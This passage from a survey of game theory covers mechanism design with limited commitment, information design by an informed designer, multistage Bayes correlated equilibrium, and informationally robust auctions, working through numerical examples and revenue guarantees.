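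It does make a difference if the seller employs a broker. Each buyer privately tells the broker their value. The broker sells the good for 3 only to a random half of the high-value buyers, and the seller sees only whether there was a sale. If every buyer deals with the broker, the seller's belief is 1 after a sale and 1/3 otherwise, as before, but a refusal now has probability zero. If the seller would take a buyer who refuses to have a high value, the second-period price after a refusal is 3, and refusing gains the buyer nothing. If the seller would take that buyer to have a low value, the price is 1, and high-value buyers would refuse in order to gain 1.8, so the arrangement would fail.

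A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* specifies a belief after every event and requires players to act optimally given those beliefs. The analyst can choose the seller's belief after a refusal, and any belief of 1/3 or more supports the broker's arrangement. This choice creates no new outcome here, because a posted price of 3 leads to the same sales with refusals on the equilibrium path.

Once the analyst has chosen the new belief, later beliefs can average to it. Suppose the belief that the buyer has a high value is 2/3 after a refusal to deal, and in a further period half of the high-value buyers and no low-value buyers would accept the next offer. Acceptance then has probability 1/3 and leads to a belief of 1, while refusal has probability 2/3 and leads to a belief of 1/2. The average is 2/3, and the original prior of 1/2 no longer matters. The weakest version of the equilibrium concept doesn't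 require this averaging and leaves every later belief free as well. Stricter versions apply Bayes' rule to whatever belief a player currently holds, as long as the next event has positive probability under that belief.

### A seller who can commit only to today's rules

A seller who could commit to both prices would ask for 3 in each period. All high-value buyers would then accept immediately, giving an average revenue of 1.5. Without that commitment, the seller faces a conflict because buyers know that anything the first sale reveals will affect the second-period price.

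The standard *revelation principle* doesn't help here because it assumes full commitment. A designer with full commitment needs to consider only mechanisms in which people report their private information truthfully, since the designer can promise not to exploit what they reveal. A seller who can't make that promise gives buyers a reason to lie. In 2001 Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz studied mechanisms in which the designer sees what people report, and found that people may then have to misreport some of the time. The high-value buyers who refuse a price of 3 in the example are doing much the same.

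In *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, Doval and Skreta (2022) put the noise in the mechanism instead, as the broker does. A designer deals with one privately informed agent over any number of periods and can commit only to the current period's mechanism. An agent who takes part sends the mechanism a private message. The mechanism then produces an allocation, such as a sale at some price, and a public output, so it also determines how much the designer learns.

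Their main result is that the outputs can be the designer's posterior beliefs. A *canonical mechanism* consists of a disclosure rule β(μ|θ), the probability of announcing the belief μ when the agent reports θ, and an allocation rule α(a|μ), the probability of the allocation a after that announcement. Every perfect Bayesian equilibrium of any such game has the same outcome as one in which the designer offers only canonical mechanisms, the agent takes part and reports truthfully, and each announced belief is correct.

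The allocation may depend on the report only through μ. If the allocation revealed anything more about the agent, the designer would end up with a belief other than μ. A seller who wants to tailor the terms of sale to the buyer must therefore accept learning more about the buyer.

Doval and Skreta use this to turn the two-period sale into an optimization problem. After the announcement μ, let q(μ) be the probability of a sale, x(μ) the expected payment and w(θ, μ) what a buyer of value θ gains from the second-period price, which must be optimal for a seller with belief μ. A buyer of value θ who reports θ′ expects

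U(θ′|θ) = Σ β(μ|θ′) [θ q(μ) − x(μ) + (1 − q(μ)) δ w(θ, μ)],

where δ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the example. The seller maximizes revenue subject to three constraints:

- *Participation.* U(θ|θ) ≥ 0 for every θ.
- *Truth-telling.* U(θ|θ) ≥ U(θ′|θ) for every θ and θ′.
- *Bayes plausibility.* β(μ|θ) ψ(θ) = μ(θ) Σ β(μ|θ′) ψ(θ′) for every μ and θ, where the sum runs over θ′.

The last condition makes each announcement accurate. Summing it over all announcements gives the usual requirement that posterior beliefs average to the prior. The zero in the participation constraint comes from an off-path belief. If a buyer refuses to take part, the seller assumes that the buyer has the highest possible value and charges accordingly.

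In the example, the best mechanism depends on δ:

| What the seller learns in period 1 | Revenue | Revenue if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's value (belief 1 or 0) | 1.5 − 0.5δ | 1.05 |
| Less than that (belief 1 or 1/3) | 0.75 + 0.75δ | 1.425 |
| Anything, with full commitment | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the seller learns the value, the second-period price after a refusal is 1, so the seller must lower the first price to 3 − 2δ to persuade high-value buyers not to wait. Learning less keeps the later price at 3 but delays half of the sales to high-value buyers. It is the better choice if δ is above 0.6, and no other mechanism does better.

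### A lottery that beats posted prices

When the buyer has two possible values, the seller needs only posted prices. Skreta showed in 2006 that, for a continuous range of values, posted prices are best among mechanisms in which the seller sees the buyer's message. Doval and Skreta show that the seller can earn more with a mechanism that hides the message from them.

Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1 and δ is again 0.9. The best posted prices are about 0.465 in the first period and 0.423 in the second, for a revenue of 0.233. A clearance sale raises slightly more, about 0.235, compared with 0.25 under full commitment. In the first period of the sale, the seller offers the good for 0.468, or a 39 per cent chance of it for 0.405, payable only if the buyer wins. Buyers with values above 0.925 buy the good outright, and those with values between 0.405 and 0.925 enter the lottery. The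 second-period price is 0.4625.

The losers of the lottery stay in the market, where they make it worthwhile to keep the second price high. The seller must not see who entered, or the losers and the people who never entered would face different prices. Nor are the entrants indifferent between winning and losing. A buyer with a value of 0.6 gains 0.195 by winning and only 0.124 by losing and buying later. When the seller sees the message, buyers themselves have to create the uncertainty by choosing at random, which they will do only if they are indifferent. This is why the earlier mechanisms could not include such a sale. (Doval and Skreta search only among mechanisms with at most one belief at which the seller holds on to the good, so an even better one may exist.)

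### Deviations by the seller and by the buyer

Bayes plausibility applies after some deviations but not others. Suppose that the seller in the two-value example was expected to ask for 3 but asks for 2. The seller knows nothing about the buyer's value beyond the prior, so the offer reveals nothing about it, and the belief is still 1/2 when the buyer responds. The buyer's strategy must specify a response to every offer, and here half of the high-value buyers accept. After a refusal, the seller charges 1 with probability 5/9 and 3 otherwise. A high-value buyer then gains 1 by accepting and 0.9 × 5/9 × 2 = 1 by waiting. The beliefs are again 1 and 1/3, with an average of 1/2, even though the exchange is off the equilibrium path. The deviation lowers the seller's revenue from 1.425 to 1.175.

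If the buyer deviates in a way that has probability zero given the mechanism on offer and the seller's current belief, the averaging condition does not restrict the seller's next belief, but it applies again from that belief onward. The main example of such a deviation is refusing to take part in a canonical mechanism.

Doval and Skreta's definition of equilibrium imposes Bayes' rule after every public history and for every mechanism, including those the seller would not offer in equilibrium. It also lets the seller return to a possibility it had earlier ruled out. For example, a seller who was certain that the buyer's value was low may decide, after an unexpected refusal, that it is high. *Sequential equilibrium*, a stricter concept that derives off-path beliefs from small mistakes by the players, doesn't allow this.

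Off-path beliefs also affect the statement of the theorem. Suppose a seller chooses at random between two mechanisms that lead to the same sales and the same beliefs if the buyer accepts, but to different beliefs if the buyer refuses. In canonical form the two mechanisms are identical, so a refusal can lead to only one belief. That belief might not both give the buyer a reason to take part and justify what the seller does next. Doval and Skreta therefore let both sides observe a public random draw before each offer, and its outcome can serve as a label for the original mechanism.

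The analysis depends on the output being public. If only the seller saw it, the seller would have private information in the next period, and their choice of the next mechanism could reveal some of it. Doval and Skreta leave open how this would change the possible outcomes.

### A designer who already knows the state

Koessler and Skreta (2022), in *Informed Information Design*, study a designer who knows the state before choosing what to disclose. The receivers see which disclosure rule the designer chose and may draw conclusions from the choice. If the rule is unexpected, Bayes' rule doesn't determine those conclusions.

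They return to the prosecutor and the judge, but let the prosecutor know whether the defendant is guilty. The judge acquits if the probability of guilt is below 1/3, imposes 20 years if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and imposes 30 years if it is 2/3 or more. The prosecutor's payoff is the number of decades. If the prior probability of guilt is 1/6, some possible investigations lead to these payoffs:

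| Judge's possible beliefs | Payoff if guilty | Payoff if innocent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (nothing disclosed) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 1 (everything disclosed) | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 or 1/3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0 or 2/3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

A prosecutor who had to choose before learning the truth would pick the third row. If the prosecutor already knows the truth, every row is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, because the judge may respond to an unexpected investigation by becoming certain that the defendant is innocent. Such a judge gives an incriminating result probability zero, so Bayes' rule doesn't require the judge to change their mind if one appears. The judge then acquits whatever the investigation finds, and the prosecutor has no reason to deviate. Even the first row is an equilibrium, although in it a prosecutor who could prove the defendant's guilt accepts an acquittal.

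Koessler and Skreta consider this unreasonable and propose a stricter test. A disclosure rule is *interim optimal* if players obey it and the designer has no credible alternative. An alternative consists of another rule and a belief under which players would obey that rule. It is credible if the belief gives positive probability only to states in which the designer would strictly gain. The third row fails because a prosecutor who knows that the defendant is guilty gains from full disclosure, and the judge can reasonably infer guilt from that choice. The second and fourth rows pass. If 20 years were the maximum sentence, the third row would pass too, because a prosecutor who knew that the defendant was guilty would already get the highest possible payoff.

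An interim-optimal rule always exists and is always a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The test for interim optimality is demanding because it lets the designer choose both the belief and the equilibrium that follow a credible deviation. A rule that passes is therefore a strong candidate, but failing is weaker evidence against a rule.

Even if the receiver can hold any belief off the equilibrium path, some outcomes can't be supported in equilibrium. In another of their examples, the designer gets 3 from action A in the good state, 1 from action B in the bad state, and 0 otherwise. The receiver wants B in the good state and A in the bad one. If the prior probability of the good state is 3/4, the best rule for a designer who commits in advance gives the designer an expected payoff of 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state. Suppose an informed designer instead discloses nothing, and the receiver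 chooses A with probability b. The designer's expected payoff is 3b in the good state and 1 − b in the bad one. For any b, at least one of these is higher than under the commitment rule, so no belief can prevent the deviation.

### Expansions in games with several stages

Bergemann and Morris's theorem on expansions covers games in which everyone acts once, at the same time. Makris and Renou (2023), in *Information design in multistage games*, extend it to games with any finite number of stages. At each stage, chance may draw a new state, and players receive signals and act. The extra signals m at stage k have probabilities

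λₖ(mₖ | θ₁…θₖ, t₁…tₖ, a₁…aₖ₋₁, m₁…mₖ₋₁),

so they can depend on all states and original signals so far, on earlier actions and on earlier extra signals. What is new compared with the one-stage case is that players may learn about one another's past actions. In a vote taken in turns, for example, a designer can decide how much later voters find out about earlier votes.

In a Bayes correlated equilibrium (BCE) of a multi-stage game, a mediator privately recommends actions at every stage. Each recommendation can depend on all states, signals, actions and recommendations up to that point. Players must be willing to obey if they have obeyed so far and expect the others to obey. Makris and Renou prove that a joint distribution of states, original signals and actions arises in a Bayes Nash equilibrium of some expansion if and only if it arises in a BCE of the base game.

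The harder direction of the proof adds an imaginary player who sees everything and reports it to a mediator, who sends the extra signals. This turns the expansion into a communication game. Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges had shown in 1986 that recommendations suffice in such games, as long as players are honest and obedient. For the other direction, the recommendations serve as the extra signals.

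It is essential that the mediator can react at every stage. In Makris and Renou's example, player 1 chooses T or B, and then player 2 chooses L or R without seeing the first choice. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| B | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 does better with B whatever player 2 does, so without further information the only equilibrium is (B, R). Applying the one-stage definition of a BCE to this table also gives only (B, R). But if player 2 sees player 1's choice, (T, L) is an equilibrium outcome.

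Player 1 can do better still. Suppose the mediator recommends T or B to player 1 with equal probability, then recommends L to player 2 if player 1 obeyed and R if not. Player 1 gets 2 from obeying T, compared with 1 from switching to B, and gets 3 from obeying B. When player 2 hears L, player 2 thinks T and B are equally likely and expects 1 from either action. Both players therefore obey, and player 1 gets 2.5 on average. No information can give player 1 more, because player 2 can always secure 1 by choosing R.

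If player 2 moves first, the payoff table is the same but (B, R) is the only possible outcome. Under any expansion, player 2 can't learn about a choice that player 1 has yet to make, and so can't punish player 1 for choosing B. An analyst who is unsure of the order of moves therefore can't rely on the predictions for a single base game.

The same restriction applies to moves by chance. In a one-stage game, an expansion is any structure that adds signals and keeps the original probabilities, but this condition is too weak when there are several stages. Makris and Renou describe a player who chooses action 0 or 1, after which chance draws a good or bad state. The good state has probability 1/2 after action 0 and 1/6 after action 1, so the player can do no better than 1/2. With an added signal, the player sees one of two equally likely values before choosing. After the first value, action 0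 always leads to the good state and action 1 never does. After the second, action 0 never does and action 1 does with probability 1/3. The original probabilities still hold on average, but the player can now reach the good state with probability 2/3. This signal gives information about a draw that hasn't happened yet, so it isn't an expansion and no BCE reproduces its effect.

### Requiring rational play off the path

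Bayes Nash equilibrium does not restrict what players do after events of probability zero, so it allows threats that nobody would carry out. In the example, player 2 hears R only if player 1 has disobeyed. The threat to choose R is credible because R is optimal if player 2 then believes that B is at least as likely as T, and the analyst is free to assume this belief.

Other threats are not credible under any belief. Give player 2 a third action, X, which always yields −1 to player 2 and 0 to player 1. Suppose the mediator recommends T or B to player 1 with equal probability and R to player 2, but switches to X if player 1 disobeys. After hearing T, player 1 obeys because T and B both yield 0. This is a BCE in which player 1's average payoff is 0.5. But player 2 would never choose X, because R yields player 2 a payoff of 1 whatever player 1 has done. If play must also be rational off the path,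 player 1 can secure at least 1 by choosing B, which rules out this outcome.

Makris and Renou prove two further equivalence theorems to deal with this. They limit the mediator to a list of permitted recommendations after each private history, and require players to be willing to obey any recommendation on the list, on or off the path. In the example, X can't be on player 2's list. When beliefs must follow Bayes' rule only on the path, the resulting outcomes are exactly those of the weakest form of perfect Bayesian equilibrium across all expansions.

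The other theorem uses a *conditional probability system*, which assigns probabilities conditional on every possible event, including events of probability zero. These must satisfy

Pr(X | Z) = Pr(X | Y) × Pr(Y | Z)

whenever X is part of Y and Y is part of Z. This restores averaging after a surprise, because the probabilities that follow an unexpected event must fit together by the usual rules. It also gives players with the same information the same beliefs. It doesn't stop a player's unexpected action from changing beliefs about things which that player could not have known, a restriction that game theorists call "don't signal what you don't know". To match this stricter form of equilibrium, the mediator has to draw a complete plan of recommendations for every contingency at the start. Drawing recommendations stage by stage would leave too little freedom in choosing off-path beliefs.

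Makris and Renou's method works for any equilibrium concept that has a revelation principle, but not every concept has one. *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) shows that the principle does not hold in general for sequential equilibrium. It holds in some important cases, including single-agent games and games with only hidden information or only hidden actions.

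## Designing mechanisms for the worst information, 2016–2025

The first-price auction has the highest revenue guarantee of the standard auctions, but a seller can use other mechanisms. From 2016, economists looked for the one with the highest guarantee of any mechanism. This was hard because there are countless mechanisms, each with its own worst case. The search became manageable when they paired it with a second problem, in which an imagined opponent of the seller chooses what the buyers know.

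### Two problems that bound each other

The seller chooses a mechanism M to maximise its revenue guarantee G(M), the lowest expected revenue M can earn across information structures and equilibria. The opponent chooses an information structure I to minimise its *potential* P(I), the highest expected revenue that any mechanism can earn in any equilibrium under I. (This is unrelated to the potential of a game.) The distribution of values is fixed in both problems, and buyers can always opt out at no cost.

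The revenue of M under I is at least G(M) and at most P(I), so G(M) can never exceed P(I). If a mechanism M and an information structure I satisfy G(M) = P(I), both are optimal, and the pair is called a *saddle point*. The single information structure I is then enough to prove that no mechanism has a better guarantee than M, because a mechanism with a better guarantee would earn more than P(I) under I, which is impossible.

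A saddle point need not exist. The classical minimax theorem covers zero-sum games, in which a pair of strategies determines the payoff. Here a mechanism and an information structure may have several equilibria with different revenues, and G uses the lowest revenue while P uses the highest. If G and P are still equal, the optimal revenue doesn't depend on which equilibrium the buyers choose.

### A single buyer

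Take the buyer whose value is uniform between 0 and 1, for whom the best posted price guarantees only 1/8. Du found a mechanism that guarantees about 0.2036. It offers the buyer any share z of the good (or any probability of getting it, if the good is indivisible) for a payment of

X(e^(z/A) − 1).

For the uniform distribution, the best constants are about A = 0.796 and X = 0.162. The marginal price then rises from 0.204 for the first fraction of the good to 0.715 for the last. A buyer who expects the good to be worth s keeps buying until the marginal price reaches s. The buyer therefore pays 0 in total if s is below 0.204, 0.796(s − 0.204) if s is between 0.204 and 0.715, and 0.407 if s is above 0.715.

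The guarantee follows from extending the sloping middle part of this payment schedule below 0.204, where it becomes negative. The new schedule is never above the real one, and it is concave because it rises in a straight line and then goes flat. More information spreads out the buyer's expected value, and spreading lowers the average of a concave function. The new schedule's average is therefore lowest, at 0.2036, when the buyer knows the value exactly. The seller earns at least this much whatever the buyer knows.

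Anne-Katrin Roesler and Balázs Szentes had already found an information structure that limits the seller to the same revenue. They were looking for the information a buyer would most like to have when the seller knows the buyer's information structure. Under the structure they found, the buyer's expected value is at least p with probability 0.2036/p, for every p between 0.204 and 0.873. Every price in that range earns 0.2036, and no other mechanism earns more. In the model of *Multi-Dimensional Screening* (2021), where one buyer considers several goods, the highest revenue the seller can guarantee also equals the revenue under the buyer's best information. The seller can achieve it by offering all the goods as one bundle at a random price.

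### Many buyers with a common value

Du's *exponential price mechanism* also works for several buyers who share a common value. Each buyer i demands an amount zᵢ between 0 and 1 and pays X(e^(zᵢ/A) − 1), regardless of the share they receive. With I buyers, the one with the lowest demand gets 1/I of that demand. The next lowest gets the same share plus 1/(I − 1) of the difference between the two lowest demands, and so on. For example, three buyers who demand 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 get 0.55, 0.25 and 0.1.

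Du sets A = 1/ln I and X = 1/(2I ln I) and proves that the guarantee approaches the good's full expected value as I grows. Suppose that every buyer asks for slightly more. Per unit of extra demand, the highest demander's share rises by 1, the second highest's by 1/2, and the lowest's by 1/I. These add up to more than ln I, whoever has made which demand. Nobody gains by asking for more in equilibrium, so the extra payments must on average be at least ln I times the expected value E[v]. By the payment rule, each buyer's payment rises at a rate of ln I × (payment + X). Adding this up over all buyers gives

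(revenue + IX) ln I ≥ E[v] ln I, so revenue ≥ E[v] − 1/(2 ln I).

Buyers who already demand the whole good can't increase their demand. Accounting for this lowers the bound by a further amount that also shrinks like 1/ln I.

The argument requires no assumption about what the buyers know, and the constants depend only on the range of possible values. With 20 buyers and constants chosen for the uniform distribution, the guarantee is already fairly close to the full 0.5.

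### The best mechanism for a common value

Du's mechanism is not optimal for a fixed number of buyers above one. Brooks and Du (2021), in *Optimal Auction Design with Common Values*, find an optimal mechanism for this case, which they call a *proportional auction*. Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, derive its formulas for the simplest example, in which a good is worth the same to two buyers, either 0 or 1 with equal probability.

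The opponent gives each buyer an independent signal xᵢ that exceeds any x ≥ 0 with probability e^(−x). Given both signals, the expected value of the good is e^(x₁ + x₂ − c) if the signals add up to less than c, and 1 otherwise. Bayes plausibility requires this expected value to average 1/2, so c is about 2.674.

Expected revenue is at most the winner's average *virtual value*, by a formula that goes back to Roger Myerson's work on auctions. The virtual value is the good's value minus an allowance for what a buyer could gain by pretending to have a slightly lower signal. With these signals, the allowance is the rate at which the expected value rises with the buyer's own signal. An exponential function rises at a rate equal to itself, so the virtual value is zero when the signals total less than c and 1 when they total more. No mechanism can therefore earn more than the probability that the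 signals total more than c, which is 0.253.

A posted price of 0.253 earns revenue of 0.253, because even a buyer with a signal of 0 expects the good to be worth that much. But if the buyers know the value, they buy only half the time, and revenue falls to 0.127.

In the proportional auction, each buyer submits a bid bᵢ, which can be any non-negative number. Let B be the total of the bids. Buyer i gets a share bᵢ ÷ max(B, c) of the good and pays a fraction bᵢ/B of a total T(B), where

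T(B) = 0.121(e^B − 1 − B)/B if B is at most c, and 0.627 − 0.373/B if B is higher.

| Bids | Shares | Payments | Price per whole unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 19% and 56% | 0.066 and 0.198 | 0.354 |
| 1 and 3 | 25% and 75% | 0.134 and 0.401 | 0.534 |

The seller treats the bids as demands and fills them in proportion, rationing the good once total demand exceeds the supply. Both buyers pay the same price per unit, which rises with total demand.

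The guarantee follows from the condition that no buyer gains by always bidding slightly more. If qᵢ is buyer i's share and tᵢ the payment, average revenue is therefore at least the average of

λ = T(B) + Σ (v ∂qᵢ/∂bᵢ − ∂tᵢ/∂bᵢ),

where the sum adds the buyers' gains from raising their bids. Brooks and Du chose the payments so that λ is 0.627 for every pair of bids when the value is 1, and never below −0.121 when it is 0. Revenue is therefore at least 0.5 × 0.627 − 0.5 × 0.121 = 0.253 under any information and in any equilibrium.

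Under the opponent's information, each buyer bidding their own signal is an equilibrium, and revenue is exactly 0.253. The limit on virtual values prevents the seller from gaining by changing the mechanism, and the limit on λ prevents the opponent from lowering revenue by changing the information. Both results hold even if whoever makes the change can also pick the new equilibrium.

The same formulas give the guarantee for more buyers. The table compares it with the first-price auction's guarantee when the good's expected value is 0.5:

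| Buyers | First-price auction | Proportional auction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.086 | 0.253 |
| 10 | 0.141 | 0.378 |
| 100 | 0.152 | 0.460 |

If the value is uniform between 0 and 1, its expected value is 0.5. With two buyers, the proportional auction guarantees revenue of at least 56 per cent of that, or 0.28, compared with 1/6 for the first-price auction. As the number of buyers grows, the proportional auction's shortfall from 0.5 shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that number.

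### Two linear programs

Brooks and Du (2024), in *On the Structure of Informationally Robust Optimal Mechanisms*, turned this approach into a general method for mechanisms. Finding the guarantee of a given mechanism is a linear program over Bayes correlated equilibria. The problem becomes nonlinear when the mechanism is also unknown, because the mechanism's probabilities multiply the weights that measure how much each obedience constraint matters.

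Brooks and Du restore linearity by simplifying the problem. They arrange each player's actions in a line, 0, 1/k, 2/k, …, k, where 0 is a safe action that never leaves the player worse off than staying away. They keep only the constraints against moving up one step and give them all the same weight. Let ω be the outcome, w(ω, θ) the designer's payoff, and m(ω|x) the probability of ω when the players choose actions x. The first program chooses m to maximise

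Σ ψ(θ) minₓ λ(x, θ), where
λ(x, θ) = Σ [w(ω, θ) m(ω|x) + k Σᵢ uᵢ(ω, θ)(m(ω|xᵢ + 1/k, x₋ᵢ) − m(ω|x))].

The first sum is over states, and the outer sum in λ is over outcomes. This λ is the same as in the proportional auction, with small steps in place of derivatives. Leaving out constraints can only make the computed worst case worse, so the result is a lower bound on the guarantee of the mechanism that the program finds.

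The second program searches for the worst information. It chooses the joint probabilities σ(x, θ) of signals and states, consistent with the prior, to minimise

Σ max_ω γ(x, ω), where
γ(x, ω) = Σ [w(ω, θ) σ(x, θ) − k Σᵢ uᵢ(ω, θ)(σ(xᵢ + 1/k, x₋ᵢ, θ) − σ(x, θ))].

The first sum runs over signals, and the outer sum in γ runs over states. The function γ generalises the virtual value. The result is an upper bound on what any mechanism can achieve under the information the program finds. The best guarantee lies between the two results, and solutions for moderate k often suggest an exact formula.

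Brooks and Du (2024) show in *Dual Reductions and the First-Order Approach for Informationally Robust Mechanism Design* that the simplification loses nothing in the limit. They start from any mechanism with a safe action and find the most tempting deviation from that action, which may be a random mix of other actions. They then find the most tempting deviation from that deviation, and so on. In the new mechanism, each player chooses only how many of these steps to take. The lower bound for this mechanism is at least as high as the original's guarantee. A similar construction works for information structures. As k grows, the first program therefore approaches the highest guarantee, and the second approaches the lowest potential.

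*A Strong Minimax Theorem for Informationally-Robust Auction Design* (Brooks and Du, 2020) proves that these two limits are equal for auctions of a single good, assuming that every combination of the bidders' possible values has positive probability. The 2024 paper extends the result to several goods.

The limits can differ for a public good. Suppose a project costs 1 and is worth the same to each of two people, either 0.8 or, with a very small probability, 0. A person who plays safe can't be made to pay, so if one person plays safe, the other would have to pay 1 for something worth at most 0.8. So it is always an equilibrium for both to play safe, and every mechanism's guarantee is zero. Yet under any information structure, some mechanism has an equilibrium in which they split the cost whenever they expect the project to be worthwhile, for a total gain of almost 0.6. The gap doesn't come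 from requiring a safe action. Brooks (2026), in a lecture titled *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, reports that if people are willing to take part in a mechanism under all information and in all equilibria, some mechanism with safe actions has a guarantee at least as high.

Brooks and Du also apply the programs to trade between a seller and a buyer who always values the good at g more than the seller does. The good is worth 0 or h to the seller, with equal probability. If only the seller knows which, as in George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, trade takes place at least when the good is worth 0. But if h is more than 2g, there is an information structure that prevents practically all trade under every mechanism without outside subsidies. If h is 1.5g, the best mechanism guarantees about 78 per cent of the gains from trade.

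### When buyers have at least certain signals

The results so far take the worst case over every expansion of the null information structure. A seller who is sure that the buyers have at least the signals in some structure S need only consider expansions of S. There are fewer of these, so the seller's best guarantee cannot fall.

The seller's best guarantee can rise a lot even if the known signals reveal little. Suppose the single buyer with a uniform value knows at least whether that value is above 1/2. A posted price of 1/2 then earns the seller 1/4, because a buyer with a higher value buys regardless of what else they learn. No mechanism can guarantee more, because the buyer may know the value exactly, in which case the maximum revenue is 1/4. The best guarantee therefore rises from 0.2036 to 0.25.

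When several buyers know their own values, the possibility that they know more rules out some schemes that would otherwise be ideal for the seller. Suppose two buyers each value a good at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and their values match 80 per cent of the time. The seller runs a second-price auction, charges each buyer 0.267 if the rival bids 2, and pays each buyer 0.067 if the rival bids 1. A buyer who knows only their own value expects to break even, so the seller gets the entire surplus. But a buyer who also knows that the rival's value is 2 will refuse to take part.

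*Revenue guarantees in auctions with a (correlated) common prior and additional information* (Yamashita, 2018) studies this problem with bidders who may know more than their own values. Under certain conditions, the second-price auction has the best revenue guarantee of any mechanism that allocates the good efficiently. The seller can't always guarantee the entire surplus, even when the bidders' values are correlated.

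Brooks and Du have begun to extend their linear programs to this setting. An action becomes a list of the signals players are known to have, and moving up a step adds a signal to the list. They say the theory does not yet explain why the textbook assumption of independent private values should be a worst case.

### Is the worst case the right case?

In their 2025 survey, subtitled "A Case for (and Against) the Worst Case", Brooks and Du also give an argument against choosing mechanisms by their worst case. They imagine one mechanism that always earns 1 and another that earns 2 except in a single strange situation, where it earns 0. The first has the higher guarantee, but few sellers would choose it. Similarly, if the buyers in the two-buyer example know nothing beyond the even prior, a posted price just below 0.5 earns almost 0.5, while the proportional auction has an equilibrium that earns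 only 0.253.

They reply that a high guarantee justifies examining a mechanism but not yet adopting it. The seller should also check whether the worst information is plausible. Independent signals and a value that rises with their sum are not especially unusual. If the worst case seems far-fetched, the seller can rule it out by assuming a lower or upper bound on what buyers know. The objection also matters less in large auctions, where the guarantee is close to the full value and no other mechanism could earn much more.

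A seller might instead ask the buyers what the information structure is. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2017), in *Informationally Robust Optimal Auction Design*, note that with three or more buyers, the seller could run the best auction for whatever structure a majority reported. Everyone reporting honestly would be an equilibrium, since no single buyer could change the majority report, but so would everyone telling the same lie. Brooks and Du add that an information structure is a simplified model of what people know, and that real buyers could hardly describe it.

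The guarantee also depends on knowing the distribution of values. In *Robust Robustness*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2024) found that many guarantees of mechanisms designed for the worst distribution in a given set fail for distributions just outside it. They propose enlarging the set to include all nearby distributions. Brooks and Du's guarantees decline only gradually as the true distribution moves away from the assumed one. If the probability of a high value in the example is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the same auction guarantees 0.4 × 0.627 − 0.6 × 0.121 = 0.179, while an auction designed for the true probability would guarantee 0.184. Small errors in the values also have little effect, since lowering the high value by 0.01 reduces the guarantee by less than 0.004.

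More than one mechanism may maximise the guarantee. For the same two buyers, Bergemann and colleagues found another mechanism with the same guarantee, in which the seller meets the buyers' demands one after the other in random order. One way to choose between such mechanisms is to compare their performance outside the worst case. *Distributionally Robust Contract Design with Deferred Inspection* (2025) does this for contracts when the distribution of types is uncertain. Infinitely many contracts are optimal in the worst case, and they differ only in their payments. The paper selects the one that collects the most from every type, so no other contract does at least as well in every case and better in some.

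Randomisation is a practical problem, because buyers of an indivisible good must trust the seller to run a lottery with exactly the right odds. This matters less for divisible goods, such as company shares. The closest real example that Brooks and Du found is the voucher auctions that privatised Soviet state assets in the 1990s. A harder problem is that every guarantee assumes equilibrium play, and a bid in a proportional auction doesn't correspond to any obvious amount of money. Brooks and Du point out that their guarantees require only that buyers notice when a slightly higher bid would be profitable, but they concede that they have no theory of which mechanisms people can learn to play.

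## Limits on information and tests on data, 2017–2026

Allowing for every expansion can make a prediction too weak to use. In the investment game with no known information, for example, we can say only that a firm invests between 0 and 77.5 per cent of the time. Researchers narrow such ranges by using data on what players did or by limiting how much the players could have known. The expansion order can show that one structure contains more information than another, but not whether the difference matters much or what happens if the analyst has described the players' information slightly wrongly.

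### Working back from choices to payoffs

The theory so far takes the payoffs as given and derives what the players might do. Empirical researchers usually have the reverse problem, because they can see what firms did but not the firms' payoffs. They can also use the obedience conditions to infer from those actions what the payoffs might be.

Suppose a researcher doesn't know a firm's gain x from investing in a good project, but finds that firms of this kind invest in every good project and in 55 per cent of bad ones. A bad project loses 1, and good and bad projects are equally common. If the firms may know anything or nothing beyond the prior, obedience requires only that x be at least 0.55. Now suppose the researcher is sure that each firm has at least a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time. Only 20 per cent of bad projects then have a favourable signal, so the firms must be investing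 in at least 35 per cent of bad projects despite an unfavourable one. They would do so only if the gains from good projects with unfavourable signals covered these losses. This requires 0.2x ≥ 0.35, so x must be at least 1.75.

The data may also contradict the assumption about information. If firms invest in 80 per cent of good projects and 20 per cent of bad ones, they can't have a signal that is right 90 per cent of the time. They would have invested in 90 per cent of the good projects and 10 per cent of the bad ones by following it, which is better for any positive x.

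Both calculations need data on the state, which researchers rarely have. A researcher who knows only that firms invest half the time can't rule out any positive x, because firms that know the state invest half the time whatever x is. Applied work therefore relies on finer data, such as bids, or on assumptions about how payoffs vary across markets.

### What bids reveal about values

Tamer, Ziani and Syrgkanis (2018), in *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information*, ask which distributions of values could have produced a set of observed bids. The researcher specifies the minimum signals that bidders have and allows them any additional information. A candidate distribution stays in the set of possible answers if some joint distribution of values, minimum signals and bids satisfies obedience and matches the data, which can be checked with a linear program.

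Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction have a common value, and their bids are independent and uniform between 0 and 1/2. Such bids can arise when one bidder knows the value, the other knows nothing, and the value averages 1/2, but they are consistent with any average value from 1/3 to 2/3. The average can't be below 1/3, because the winning bid averages 1/3 and the bidders would lose money. If the average value is V, a bidder who always bid 1/2 would always win and earn V − 1/2 on average, so each bidder must already earn at least that much. Together they earn V − 1/3, so 2(V − 1/2) ≤ V − 1/3, and V is at most 2/3. The lower limit is attained if the good is always worth twice the lower bid, and the upper limit if it is always worth twice the higher bid, provided each bidder knows only their own signal.

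Bergemann, Brooks and Morris's bound on first-price auctions must hold whatever the bids are, so it uses only one family of deviations. With data, a researcher can look for the most profitable deviation against the observed bids. In an example from Tamer and colleagues, the older bound is twice as large as the range consistent with the data.

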